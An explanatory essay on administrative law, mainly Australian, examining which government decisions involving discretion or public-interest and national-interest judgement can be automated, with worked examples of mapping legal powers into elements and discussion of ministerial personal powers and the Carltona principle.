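# Government decisions that should not be automated: public-interest judgement and discretion

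## What discretion, public interest and automated decisions mean

Governments decide who receives a pension, who may run a childcare centre and who may stay in the country. Lawyers call such decisions about particular people and businesses administrative decisions. Automated decision-making means using a computer system to carry out all or part of such a decision. Some administrative decisions follow from facts and arithmetic, while others depend on somebody's judgement of what is fair in the case or what would serve the community as a whole. It is much less clear that a computer may properly make decisions that depend on judgement. Many of the terms below come from Australia, where welfare and tax agencies have used decision software for more than twenty years and official guidance discusses the problem directly.

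The amount of an Australian age pension is a matter of arithmetic. The pension is means-tested, and a formula in the social security legislation fixes the amount. The Department of Social Services' *5.5.1.10 Single Age pensioner, no children* gives a worked example at the rates that applied before September 2009. The maximum rate is $10,392.20 a year. The pensioner has an income of $4,512.20, which is $1,756.20 above the income a pensioner could have without any reduction. Subtracting 40 per cent of that excess, $702.48, from the maximum and dividing by 26 gives $372.68 a fortnight. The deduction for single pensioners has since risen from 40 to 50 cents in the dollar, according to the same department's *5.5.1 Samples of pension rate calculations*, but the method is the same. If two officials get different figures from the same facts, at least one of them has made a mistake.

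Suppose a minister has the power to let a person who does not qualify for an ordinary visa stay in the country if the minister thinks this would be in the public interest. One applicant has lived there for twelve years and has two children at school. He also has a conviction for fraud and lied on an earlier application. A computer can retrieve these facts, but no record shows how much the children's schooling should count against the lie, or whether granting the request would damage public confidence in the immigration rules. Two conscientious ministers could read the same file and disagree without either being mistaken.

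### The legal terms

*Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, describes a primary decision as an original administrative decision that affects an individual and is final or determinative of the matter. Granting or refusing a licence is an example. A conclusion reached along the way, such as a finding about where the applicant lives, does not usually count as a separate decision in Australian law. Software often produces these intermediate conclusions.

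A duty leaves the official no choice once certain facts are present. For example, an agency that must pay every applicant over 18 must pay a 19-year-old. A discretion is a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes, or to decide how much weight each consideration deserves. A regulator has a discretion if it may choose whether to open an investigation. An evaluative judgement is a decision about whether a case meets an open standard, such as whether a licence applicant is a "fit and proper person". A public-interest test is a legal standard under which an official decides whether an outcome, such as releasing a government document, serves the community as a whole. A national-interest test is the version concerned with the state's security, economy or foreign relations, and a minister might apply it to a foreign company's bid for a port.

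Official sources differ on what counts as discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, treats "fit and proper person" and "public interest" as instances of discretion. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), for agencies that want new legislation drafted, separates provisions that confer a discretion from provisions that require evaluation against given criteria. This distinction is useful because a power can involve one without the other. A regulator that must license every fit and proper applicant has a difficult evaluation to make but no choice about what follows from it. An agency that may waive a fee for anyone with a concession card can easily check whether a person has one, but must still choose whether to waive the fee. The minister in the immigration example must form a view of the public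 interest and may still have to decide whether to use the power.

A single sentence of legislation can also require both a factual check and an evaluation. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) give two invented laws as examples in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to an Australian Senate committee. Under the first, a person receives a benefit if a particular database lists her as a citizen. A clerk or a program could look this up, and nothing else affects the result. Under the second, the benefit goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. Citizenship can still be looked up, but to judge the risk of poverty, somebody has to assess how this person's life is likely to go, given her debts, health and relatives.

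The University of Technology Sydney (2026) compares automating simple decisions to using a calculator for a hard sum, and contrasts them with decisions that have no single right answer, where the task is to weigh factors and reach the preferable result. In Australian merits review, a tribunal reconsiders an official's decision and can replace it with the "correct or preferable" one, which means the correct decision where the law and the facts leave one answer and the preferable decision where they leave several. The law still limits the choice. A minister who ignored the children altogether, or who refused the request because of the man's surname, would have acted unlawfully. Within those limits there is a range of lawful outcomes, and no list of correct answers against which anyone could test a program.

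### Five uses of an automated system

Australian guidance on automated decisions also covers decisions in which a human takes part. The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists five uses of an automated system, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel repeated the list in March 2026. The table applies these uses to the case of the man who wants to stay.

| Use | In the immigration example | What its suitability depends on |
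|---|---|---|
| Making the decision | The software grants or refuses the request | Whether the law and the facts leave only one answer, and whether legislation permits software to give it |
| Recommending a decision | The software proposes refusal and the minister signs | Whether the minister is really able to disagree |
| Supporting the decision-maker | The minister's screen shows the relevant law and policy beside the file | Whether the material is accurate, current and relevant to this case |
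| Summarising, or making a preliminary assessment | The software reduces 400 pages to two | Whether something that could change the outcome has dropped out |
| Finding facts | The software matches travel and police records to the man | Whether the records are right, and are his |

Even a step in the table that seems harmless can do damage. If a data match attaches another man's conviction to the file, that error may decide the case before the minister opens it. The Attorney-General's Department accepts that some automated steps influence the final decision so much that they may need the same safeguards as a fully automated decision.

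Recommendations are the hardest to classify. The Attorney-General's Department's examples of partial automation include a computer that recommends a decision and an official who signs it after little or no analysis of her own. The software has in substance made a decision that is formally the official's. A person decides in substance only through meaningful human involvement, which means participation by someone with the authority, information and time to reach a different result.

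This is already in dispute in Australia. The agency that runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disability, planned to have assessors interview participants using a tool called I-CAN. A spokesperson said the tool was not an automated system, since trained people would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that it plainly is one, because under the announced model staff could not amend the plan the tool generated and could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. They are right under the definition used here, because an interviewer who supplies the inputs but cannot change the output is taking part in an automated decision.

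The consequences for the person affected also matter. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to examine a system more closely, and to plan how they would repair its errors, if its decisions could do serious harm rather than have brief, easily reversed effects. An automated identity check at an airport gate may be acceptable because an officer is nearby to deal with a failed match. The same check would need much more care if a failure stopped someone's income.

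### Rules-based systems, learning systems and language models

A rules-based system applies conditions that people have written in advance, in the form "if this, then that". The pension calculation works this way, and so does most automated decision-making in the Australian government, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The same input always produces the same output, and in principle anyone can trace a result back to the rule that produced it. In practice, tracing a result depends on someone having documented the rules. The software that calculates the age pension is over 40 years old, and the Australian National Audit Office found that its rules exist only in the source code.

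A learning system is software that developers train on examples, often past cases and their outcomes, until its outputs fit the patterns in them. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a law under which an agency must make a payment if it is for a charitable purpose. Without a complete written definition of "charitable purpose", the software infers from earlier applications and decisions whether a new application probably qualifies. It can take in more factors than a set of written rules could, but it can also reproduce whatever bias the earlier officials had. Even its programmers may be unable to give the reasons for a particular result. Learning systems are attractive precisely where criteria are hard to write down, as they are for this open standard, whereas the department's example for rules is an applicant's age.

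A language model is a learning system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An official can give it a file and ask for a summary, a draft letter or a recommendation with reasons. It needs no prior list of conditions, so it can answer almost any question, including whether a man should stay in the country. Its answers may vary between attempts and may contain statements that the file does not support. The reasons it writes may not describe how it arrived at its answer.

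### The case for automation

The strongest argument for automation is the amount of work. In June 2025, 2.67 million people received the age pension, and each was due a correct payment every fortnight. No agency could sensibly calculate those payments by hand. Australia's Administrative Review Council, an advisory body on administrative law, studied decision software in 2004. CIO's *Government review finds humans better experts than software* reported that the tax office and the welfare agency Centrelink were among the heaviest users because of the number of transactions they handled. The practice is now routine. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a review by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, covered 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and lists social services, migration, biosecurity, aged care and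 veterans' entitlements as areas of use.

Speed matters to applicants too. Software can register a business name or approve a low-risk noise certificate for a drone almost at once, which leaves trained staff more time for cases that need them. An agency can also handle a sudden rise in claims more easily with software than by recruiting and training people.

Automation can also improve the quality of decisions. The council's 2004 report, on which the Attorney-General's Department still relies, found that complex legislation makes human error likely. Parliament often amends the law, so an official may have to apply one version to a claim from March and another to a claim from August, and she may be new, undertrained and behind with her work. Well-designed software applies the right version every time. It also treats identical cases identically, and it can exclude considerations that ought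 not to count, such as an official's irritation with a rude applicant. Anyone defending human judgement has to compare automation with officials working in these conditions rather than with ideal ones.

The age pension also suggests the limits of these benefits. The Australian National Audit Office reported in January 2026 that an estimated $5 billion in age pension payments was wrong over the three years to June 2024, with $3.67 billion overpaid and $1.33 billion underpaid. *ANAO reveals more than $5 billion in incorrect administration of age pension* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that almost 75 per cent of the errors centred on assets that people had not declared or had declared incorrectly, so the main problem was the information used in the calculation rather than the arithmetic. Although the calculation itself was fast, applicants waited an average of 48 days for a decision while limited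 staff worked through complex procedures.

The software has failed as well. An update in June 2010 introduced an error that went undetected for years, in part because calculations were highly automated and the agency told staff to trust them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules*. Accounting Times reports the agency's figures as 175,032 pension recipients affected and an estimated $37 million overpaid. The agency had no process for calculating payments independently, and its staff had little training in doing so by hand. Lawyers and psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking, and the agency had trained its staff to do this. A coding error affects every case the code processes, not only the cases of one official who misunderstands a rule. Even a pure formula, which is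 still the best candidate for automation, needs people to check the inputs and the code.

### Which parts need a person

Most powers involve both arithmetic and judgement. In the immigration example, software may be able to establish the man's identity, when he arrived and whether he was convicted. Deciding how serious the fraud was requires evaluation, and the final weighing requires more. Asking whether "the decision" as a whole can be automated is therefore not very useful. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council took the view that software should generally decide only the elements that involve no discretion, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman still advises agencies to avoid automating discretions until they have independent legal advice. One danger is fettering, in which an official unlawfully gives up a discretion by applying a fixed rule without considering the individual case.

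Having a person take the final step does not remove that danger. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, an article on administrative law, argues that the threat lies in how using an algorithm changes the relationships between the people around it, leaving them with less discretion than the legislature and the public expect, even though the algorithm has no discretion of its own. A minister who receives a two-page summary, a risk score and a draft refusal has the same legal power as before but may have much less occasion to use it.

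Anyone deciding whether to automate a power therefore has to work out which parts of the decision need a person, and why. The reason affects what that person needs. Someone checking for bad data needs the original records and enough time to compare them with the system's output. Someone judging the public interest needs those too, along with the freedom to reach a different decision.

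## How to find the judgement in a legal power

Agencies tend to name decisions by their outcome, which is a poor guide to how much judgement they involve. "Granting a licence" can mean checking a date of birth and a payment, or forming a view of somebody's character. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to map whether the path to a decision involves judgement or discretion. Such a map divides the power into its elements, the separate questions somebody has to answer to reach the outcome.

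### Mapping the elements

A workable map takes five steps.

1. Collect every provision that affects the decision, including definitions, regulations, exceptions and waivers.
2. Write each condition as a separate question, and note whether the applicant must meet all the conditions, any one of them, or all of them unless an exception applies.
3. Mark each question as fact, calculation, evaluation or choice.
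4. Record who must be satisfied of the answer, and whether the question comes from an Act, a regulation, a policy manual or office practice.
5. Try the marks on awkward cases, and ask a second person to mark the same list without seeing the first person's answers.

Facts and calculations have one right answer, even when officials disagree about it. Evaluation is the evaluative judgement defined earlier, and choice is the discretion, meaning the freedom that remains once the official has settled all the conditions. German law also separates evaluation from choice, and uses the term "margin of assessment" for evaluation that courts review only in part.

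Collecting and separating the provisions helps prevent ordinary misreading. *Computer says "no"*, a 2017 article by the Australian barrister Hogan-Doran, summarises four sources of error that the Administrative Review Council identified in applying legislation. The relevant provisions may be scattered across several Acts. They may combine in complicated ways, with alternatives and with exceptions to preconditions. Particular terms may be hard to interpret, and an official may misjudge how wide a discretion is. Only the last concerns discretion, so a power that involves no judgement can still be difficult to code.

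The map needs a name or office against each element because legislation gives powers to particular people or bodies. Miller, in *A New 'Machinery of Government'?*, written while he was Ombudsman of New South Wales, explains that Parliament gives a statutory function to a legal person, either a human being or a body such as a statutory corporation, and that nobody can delegate the function to an automated system. One decision may also involve several people. For example, a doctor may have to certify that a claimant cannot work before an official decides what to pay the claimant. Software that lets the official fill in the doctor's answer changes who decides whether the claimant can work.

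In his speech *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making*, McMillan (2007), then Commonwealth Ombudsman, told agencies to distinguish the legislative, policy and procedural rules in a system and to identify the source of each. Suppose a system rejects every application with fewer than two referees. The rejection is correct if the Act requires two. But if the requirement began as two boxes on a form, an official could always have accepted one good referee, and the system is enforcing an office habit as if it were law.

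### The Administrative Review Council's position

The practice of dividing a decision into elements owes much to the Administrative Review Council's 2004 report. The council surveyed the systems that Australian agencies were using or planning. Some of the systems in McMillan's summary of the results came close to judgement, such as those to rank defence officers eligible for promotion, evaluate commercial tenders and trigger consideration of whether to sanction a nursing home. The council's general advice to limit software to the elements without discretion applied to systems that make decisions, not to systems that help a person make them.

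The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide repeats the council's reasons, and the nursing-home system can illustrate them. Suppose the software imposed a sanction whenever a home breached three standards, instead of alerting an official. A home that flooded last week would receive the same sanction as one that had neglected its residents for years. This would fetter the official's discretion, because nobody would have considered the individual home. In a district with only one nursing home, the rule might close it over faulty paperwork, and a court could find that outcome unreasonable. Officials must also take relevant considerations into account and leave out irrelevant ones. Software with a fixed list of inputs could easily fail to do either, for example by ignoring that the owner had already replaced the manager or by counting a complaint that inspectors had dismissed.

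Some critics at the time wanted a stricter rule. The National Welfare Rights Network told CIO that rule-based systems were not appropriate for administrative decisions, because no logic tree could cover every possibility in a discretionary one. The network was probably right about discretion, but its conclusion would also rule out software that applies a pension formula. McMillan, who sat on the council, suggested to the same publication that a computer could decide grant applications "if you have ten criteria you were going to look at". That is too generous, because the number of criteria does not matter much. A program that can handle ten questions about dates and amounts very well may still be unsuited to a single question about benefit to the community.

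The council's position is advice that Australian courts have not yet made law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that the courts have given no clear and definitive guidance on whether a person must exercise every discretion personally. An agency that finds an evaluation or a choice on its map can therefore conclude that automating this part of the power carries the most legal risk, but not that it would be unlawful.

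### Markers of discretion

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide gives four signs that a provision may contain discretion:

- it gives the decision-maker a range of options;
- it uses words such as "the decision-maker may" or "the Secretary may";
- it sets a standard that takes broad judgement to apply, such as "fit and proper person" or "public interest";
- it requires the decision-maker to consider whether he or she has reached a state of satisfaction about a precondition.

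The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) gives examples instead of signs. Its March 2026 note contrasts decisions based on objective criteria with decisions that involve judgement, and lists six of the latter: whether to start an investigation, whether to grant a licence, whether a person is fit and proper, whether a person has appropriate qualifications, whether a person has made reasonable efforts, and whether a course of action is in the public interest. Few people would overlook the judgement in the last. "Appropriate qualifications" and "reasonable efforts" are more useful examples, because they often appear in a list of documents to check and look like another document.

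Starting an investigation is mainly a choice, and deciding whether someone made reasonable efforts is an evaluation. Granting a licence may be either of these or neither, depending on the conditions. For example, if an Act requires a council to license every dog whose owner has paid $40 and supplied a microchip number, the licensing decision involves no judgement.

An earlier version of the note, OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), also included a general test that the more human cognition a decision requires, the riskier it is to automate. The March 2026 version omits this test. The test was doubtful because a decision can take a lot of mental work without requiring much judgement. McMillan describes a compensation system at Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs that guided officials through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and 9,700 rules. Following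 those rules unaided would have taken a great deal of cognition, yet this was where software helped most. The department estimated that 30 per cent fewer officers were deciding 30 per cent more claims. Deciding whether a man's excuse for a missed appointment was reasonable does require judgement, but it may take an official only a minute.

### Where the markers mislead

The word "may" has several uses in legislation. "A person may apply for a licence" gives an option to the applicant and none to the official. "The Registrar may issue a replacement card to a licence holder who reports a theft and pays $20" looks like a discretion, but a court might read it as giving the Registrar authority to issue cards, without any freedom to refuse somebody who has met both conditions. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act, which Hogan-Doran quotes, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to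 be used for any purpose for which the minister "may, or must" make a decision. A search for "may" would find this section, but the section covers duties as well as discretions, and somebody would have to read the provisions behind it to learn which decisions involve a choice. (Whether such a section is enough to authorise automated discretion is a separate question, for a later section.)

A requirement that the Registrar be "satisfied" of something can also suggest judgement where there is none. If the Registrar must grant a licence once satisfied, there is no choice of outcome, and if the Registrar need only be satisfied that the applicant is over 18, there is no evaluation either. The wording still matters because the legal condition is the Registrar's own state of mind. Someone challenging the decision can ask whether the Registrar was ever satisfied, and on what material. The map therefore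 records who must be satisfied even where the question is simple.

A provision that lists several options does not always give the official a choice, so the reader has to check whether anything in the law determines which option applies. For example, an Act may set three licence fees according to the size of the business, and a program can then select the right one. But if the Act lets the official decide between a warning, a fine and a suspension, there is a choice to make.

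The errors described so far make a power look more discretionary than it is. A more dangerous error is to treat a word as naming a fact when applying it requires evaluation. The word "couple" is an example. A marriage certificate is easy to check, but welfare law commonly treats some unmarried people as couples too. Imagine two friends in their sixties who have shared a house for nine years. They have a joint account for bills and separate savings, they holiday together, and each has named the other in her will. Two officials could agree on every detail and still disagree about whether the women count as a couple under the law, so more evidence about their finances might not settle the question.

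Even the pension calculation, used earlier as the model of a decision without judgement, can depend on an evaluation. The pensioner in that example was single, and someone had to establish that before applying the formula. Her own answer is usually enough, but if it is disputed, a program that infers a relationship from a shared address is making an evaluation, even though the field on the screen allows only "yes" or "no". "Resident", "dependent" and "carer" can hide evaluations in the same way. The safest approach is to have a sceptical colleague invent a case to test each apparent fact.

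### Policy choices in the code

Before an agency can automate a rule that jobseekers must make reasonable efforts to find work, somebody has to turn "reasonable efforts" into a business rule, which is an instruction precise enough for software to apply. The rule might be ten job applications a fortnight. Parliament did not choose that number, and it will be too low for some people and impossible for someone who lives two hours from the nearest employer. Whoever chose it has made policy, perhaps without noticing. OPC's 2025 note suggested a more cautious method for such decisions, in which an agency writes down the circumstances in which the usual decision-maker would always, or never, be satisfied, and leaves the cases in between open. The March 2026 version omits this suggestion.

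Even rules that seem to need no interpretation involve choices of this kind. In an experiment by Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog, Lisa Shay and John Nelson, 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits. Each program had to count the violations in a sensor's record of a car's speed over an hour-long commute and issue mock tickets. The programmers did not collaborate, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre. *We Robot conference 2: law as algorithm*, Robohub's report on the researchers' presentation, concluded that even rules as simple as speed limits required unexpected consideration. If a car stays above the limit for two minutes, for example, the programmer must decide whether that is one violation or a new one at every reading. She must also decide whether to ignore an excess of half a kilometre an hour, as a police officer at the roadside probably would without thinking.

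Lawyers also differ in how they turn the same law into formal rules. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders converted the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act into a formal logic of obligations, permissions and exceptions. When they worked alone, between 0 and 10 per cent of their terms matched exactly, and none of their rules did. Including those that matched in meaning but not in wording raised agreement to around 50 per cent for terms, but only to 3 per cent for rules.

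In the second half of the experiment, the coders met to agree on a list of terms and then wrote their rules separately. The average overall similarity of their work rose from about 4 to about 58 per cent. Agreeing on vocabulary probably helped a great deal, but the coders were also working on different provisions by then. The earlier provisions were exceptions for "fair dealing" with copyright material, and fairness is an open standard, so the later text may have been easier to code consistently. Three coders are also too few to establish how often lawyers in general would diverge. A low match between two sets of rules does not prove that they would lead to different decisions, because people can write the same instruction in many ways.

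Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, avoided that last difficulty by comparing outcomes. They had nine language models convert each of ten provisions of European Union law into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. One was the right not to be subject to automated decision-making under European data-protection law. Another language model identified the conditions that appeared in more than one tree. A logic solver then searched for every combination of answers for which two trees gave opposite results, and a model rewrote selected combinations as short factual stories for a lawyer to examine.

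Trees that shared most of their structure still disagreed on many cases. On one provision of the EU's AI Act, the models split evenly over whether it prohibited police from using an AI system that categorises people by race from their biometric data, and legal commentators disagree about this too. Vernie and Grabmair chose complex provisions open to different interpretations, so the results do not give an error rate for ordinary legislation. A logically possible combination of answers may also be very rare in practice. But the study shows that reading two versions side by side is a weak check, because versions that look alike can give different answers to the same person.

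Differences of this kind have affected real elections. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) recounts how legislation in New South Wales left it unclear which transfer of votes counted as the "last" when several candidates won seats at the same count. The official software specification contradicted itself, and the certified software implemented the defective reading, which changed the result of a council election. The paper's main study examines Italy's 2022 general election, where the electoral law does not fully determine how to count the proportional vote. Different people are elected depending on how the law is coded, and the study traces every affected seat to a named person.

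Vote counting also shows that ambiguity and evaluation are different problems. The law needs a single rule for which transfer counts as the last, and once a court or Parliament has supplied it, software can apply it to every count. But no general rule can settle in advance whether each future applicant is a fit and proper person. A question that is ambiguous but needs no evaluation should therefore stay marked as a fact or a calculation, with a note that lawyers, not programmers, must settle its meaning before anyone writes code. Miller expects mistakes in translating law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful conduct in government automation, and points out that the people affected, and even the agency, can find them hard to detect.

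An agency can test its own map of a power by having two teams, each with a lawyer and a programmer, code the power separately and run both versions on the same invented cases. Every disagreement would point to a coding mistake, an ambiguity or an evaluation that somebody had marked as a fact. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since people with the same training can share a misreading and there is no complete set of correct answers to check against. As the 2025 paper on formalising law notes, only the courts can interpret a provision authoritatively, and they do so only when someone brings a case about it.

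### A licence with six elements

Suppose an Act regulates private security firms. The Registrar must grant a licence if satisfied that the applicant is at least 18, has paid the fee, has no conviction in the past ten years, has appropriate qualifications and is a fit and proper person. But the Minister may refuse an application if the Minister considers refusal to be in the public interest. The fee is $200 plus $15 for each guard. The finished map might look like this.

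| Element | Mark | Who must be satisfied | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 18 | Fact | Registrar | The applicant's documents give two dates of birth |
| Fee paid | Calculation, then fact | Registrar | A receptionist sometimes watches the door |
| No conviction in ten years | Fact, once lawyers have settled what it means | Registrar | The guilty plea is over ten years old and the sentence is not |
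| Appropriate qualifications | Evaluation | Registrar | The applicant trained at a foreign police academy |
| Fit and proper person | Evaluation | Registrar | She has an old conviction for assault |
| Refusal in the public interest | Evaluation and choice | Minister | She is honest, but her main investor may not be |

The applicant's age is a question of fact, not evaluation, even when her documents conflict. She was born on one day, and the Registrar has to decide which document to believe. A program can pass most applicants on this element, but it needs a way to send conflicting documents to a person.

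The fee for a firm with 12 guards is $380. Calculating it is simple arithmetic, but it may be unclear who counts as a guard, such as a receptionist who watches the door at lunchtime. If the Act defines a guard as anyone who holds a guard's permit, whether the receptionist counts is a question of fact. If it defines a guard as anyone whose work is "substantially" protective, the Registrar has to evaluate the receptionist's work, though the answer changes the fee by only $15. The regulations may also let the Registrar waive the fee for hardship, which would add both an evaluation and a choice that do not appear in the main section.

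A lawyer must settle what the condition about convictions means before a programmer can code it. If the applicant pleaded guilty to fraud in November 2016, was sentenced in February 2017 and applies in December 2026, ten years have passed since her plea but not since her sentence. If the period is counted back from the Registrar's decision instead of the application, and the decision is delayed until March 2027, she would meet the condition whether it runs from the plea or the sentence. The lawyer must also decide whether to count foreign convictions and convictions that a court has since set aside. The answers to these questions apply to every applicant, so a program can then make the comparison.

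The word "appropriate" means the Registrar must evaluate the qualifications, as in OPC's list. If the regulations said that only three named certificates qualify, the Registrar would only have to check whether the applicant held one, which is a question of fact. If the agency had drawn up the list itself as guidance, the Registrar could reasonably accept those certificates without further thought, but would still have to consider whether other training, such as at a foreign police academy, was appropriate for running this firm.

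The "fit and proper person" test overlaps with the conviction test. An assault conviction from 12 years ago does not disqualify the applicant under the ten-year rule, but it may still bear on her fitness to run a firm whose guards use force, as may her conduct since then. If a program checks the ten-year rule, records "pass" and discards the criminal record, the Registrar loses information that may matter when deciding whether she is fit and proper.

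The public-interest refusal involves two decisions. The Minister must first form a view of the public interest, perhaps weighing police suspicions about the investor against a regional hospital's need for a security firm. The word "may" then appears to leave the Minister free to grant the licence even if that view favours refusal, although a lawyer should confirm that reading. This element is the easiest to leave out of the software, because the applicant has no box to complete for it and in most cases the Minister will do nothing. If the system issues a licence as soon as the Registrar has settled the other five elements, the Minister may never get the chance to consider refusing it.

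## Public-interest and national-interest decisions, and who must make them

In the security-licence example, the Registrar settled five of the elements, but only the Minister could refuse a licence in the public interest. Real legislation often divides decisions this way. A power that only the named office-holder may exercise is called a personal power. Officials hold other public-interest powers and use them every day. Anyone planning to automate part of such a decision needs to know which kind of power it involves, because a minister cannot pass a personal power to a senior official, let alone to a program, unless Parliament has allowed it.

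### Six kinds of decision

The table covers five Australian powers and one English power. "Legality only" means a court can set aside an unlawful decision but cannot substitute its own view of the public interest.

| Power | Who decides | What the decision-maker weighs | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention in a migration case (Migration Act, s 351) | The minister, personally | Whether a more favourable decision than the tribunal's is in the public interest | Courts, legality only |
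| Visa refusal in the national interest (Migration Act, s 501(3)) | The minister, personally | Whether there is a reasonable suspicion that the person fails the character test, and whether refusal is in the national interest | Courts, legality only |
| Foreign-investment screening (Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act) | The Treasurer, or officials as the Treasurer's delegates | Whether the investment would be contrary to the national interest | Generally courts, legality only |
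| Public-interest stage of a prosecution (Prosecution Policy of the Commonwealth) | The Director of Public Prosecutions and the office's lawyers | Whether the public interest requires a prosecution that the evidence would support | Mainly within the office, though a court can halt an abusive prosecution |
| Disclosure of official information (Freedom of Information Act) | Authorised officials, or a minister for the minister's own documents | Whether disclosure now would, on balance, be contrary to the public interest | Merits review by the Information Commissioner, then a tribunal |
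| Planning call-in (England's Town and Country Planning Act, s 77) | The Secretary of State | Whether to take an application away from the local council, and then whether to grant it | Courts, legality only |

The earlier example of the man with a fraud conviction and two children at school involves ministerial intervention. This power lets the minister give an applicant a better result than the tribunal did, even one the tribunal had no power to give. Lawyers have called provisions of this kind "dispensing provisions" and "ministerial overrides", according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Constitutional case*.

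The Migration Act provides two main ways to refuse a visa on character grounds. An official can refuse a visa to a person who fails the character test, for example because of a prison sentence of a year or more, and a tribunal can usually reconsider that refusal. The minister can also refuse a visa personally in the national interest, without hearing from the person first, and the tribunal cannot review that decision. When officials decide, they follow written directions from the minister, which change with politics. One version gave more weight to a person's ties to Australia. After a row over criminals who had kept their visas, the government replaced it in 2024 with one that puts community safety first, as The Conversation's *Albanese government gives new ministerial direction on visa appeals* reported. The new direction applied to the tribunal as well as the department.

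Even a broad national-interest power has legal limits. Under section 501BA of the same Act, the minister can personally set aside a tribunal decision that let someone keep a visa. In 2025 two Federal Court judges held that the minister must do so within a reasonable time of the tribunal's decision. The minister had acted in time in the first case, but in the second, decided days later, Justice Horan quashed the minister's decision. This was apparently the first such win for a non-citizen, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Federal Court puts limits on minister's personal powers to reverse tribunal decisions*.

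The foreign-investment legislation does not define the national interest, so government policy lists the relevant factors, including national security, competition, tax, the effect on the economy and the community, and the character of the investor. A foreign pension fund's bid for a small stake in a supermarket chain is unlikely to raise concerns, and a Treasury official can approve it as the Treasurer's delegate. If a company owned by a foreign government bids for a port, the Treasurer will probably want to decide personally.

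Prosecutors must first ask whether there is a reasonable prospect of conviction. Suppose a 74-year-old woman in poor health claimed $3,000 in benefits she was not entitled to, and has since repaid the money. Even if the evidence is overwhelming, a lawyer in the Director's office must still decide whether a trial would be in the public interest, considering her age and health, the seriousness of the offence and whether others need deterring. Prosecutors make such decisions every working day under a published policy, mostly without a minister's involvement.

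Freedom-of-information officers also routinely apply a public-interest test, and Parliament has given them more guidance than most decision-makers get. For certain classes of document, the Act lists factors in favour of release, such as informing public debate, and forbids officials to count embarrassment to the government as a reason for refusing. It does not specify how much weight to give informed debate against, say, the privacy of a junior employee named in the document.

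In England, councils decide most planning applications. The Secretary of State may call in an application and decide it instead, but by policy does so sparingly, usually when it raises issues of more than local importance, as with a tower that would overshadow a World Heritage site. An independent inspector normally holds an inquiry and recommends a decision, which the Secretary of State may reject.

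### Why a law names one person

Parliament may want somebody to answer for the decision. A minister who intervenes under section 351 must give both Houses of Parliament a statement of reasons, including why the minister thought the result was in the public interest. Members can then question the minister, and voters can remove the government. A national-interest decision may also affect relations with another country, and an official in a licensing branch could hardly take responsibility for that.

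Some decisions depend on secret or diplomatic information. The Treasurer may know from an intelligence briefing that a bidder for a port has links to a foreign military, or that a refusal this week would upset a trade negotiation. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to a system or official with access only to the application form. It is a weaker reason to require a minister to decide personally, since officials with security clearances often hold the same information and usually prepare the briefing.

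Giving a decision to a named person can also make room for mercy. Section 351 applies after a tribunal has confirmed a refusal under the ordinary rules. In *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023), the High Court of Australia's leading case on the section, Justice Edelman described exceptional charity and equity as part of the foundations of the power. Mercy is partly for people whose circumstances the rule-makers did not foresee, which is one reason it is hard to write rules for it.

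The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells agencies that a law authorising automated decisions must name someone, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for them. Such laws usually treat the system's decision as if that person, often the minister, had made it, so Parliament knows whom to question. But a minister who has never seen the file cannot bring confidential knowledge to the decision or take pity on the applicant.

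### The Carltona principle

Ministers need not personally exercise most of the statutory powers given to them. During the Second World War, an official in the British Ministry of Works signed a notice requisitioning a factory that belonged to a food company, Carltona Ltd. The company argued that the minister responsible had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1943. Ministers have too many functions to carry out themselves, so officials may ordinarily act for them. The official's decision counts in law as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

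In Justice Edelman's account, an official acting under the Carltona principle is the minister's agent, while a delegate exercises the power as his or her own, with independent discretion. A statute can exclude both arrangements, as section 351 does by providing that only the minister may exercise the power.

Officials can still help a minister exercise a power that the minister must exercise personally. The High Court of Australia has relied on Justice Brennan's 1986 judgment in *Peko-Wallsend*, which accepts that a department may analyse, evaluate and condense the material for a minister. In that case, the department had left mining companies' submissions about the true location of a uranium deposit out of its brief. If the law requires a minister to consider a fact and the department leaves it out, the minister cannot defend the decision on the ground that they did not know the fact.

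The Carltona principle gives little support to decisions made by software, because it covers duly authorised officers of a department and a program is not an officer. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel considers that an agency needs express legislative authority before a system can make a decision under legislation.

### Two requests that never reached the minister

The power in section 351 involves two decisions. The minister first decides whether to consider a case and, if so, then decides whether a more favourable result would be in the public interest. Only the minister personally can make these decisions. The minister has no duty to make either, and nobody can force the minister to look at a request.

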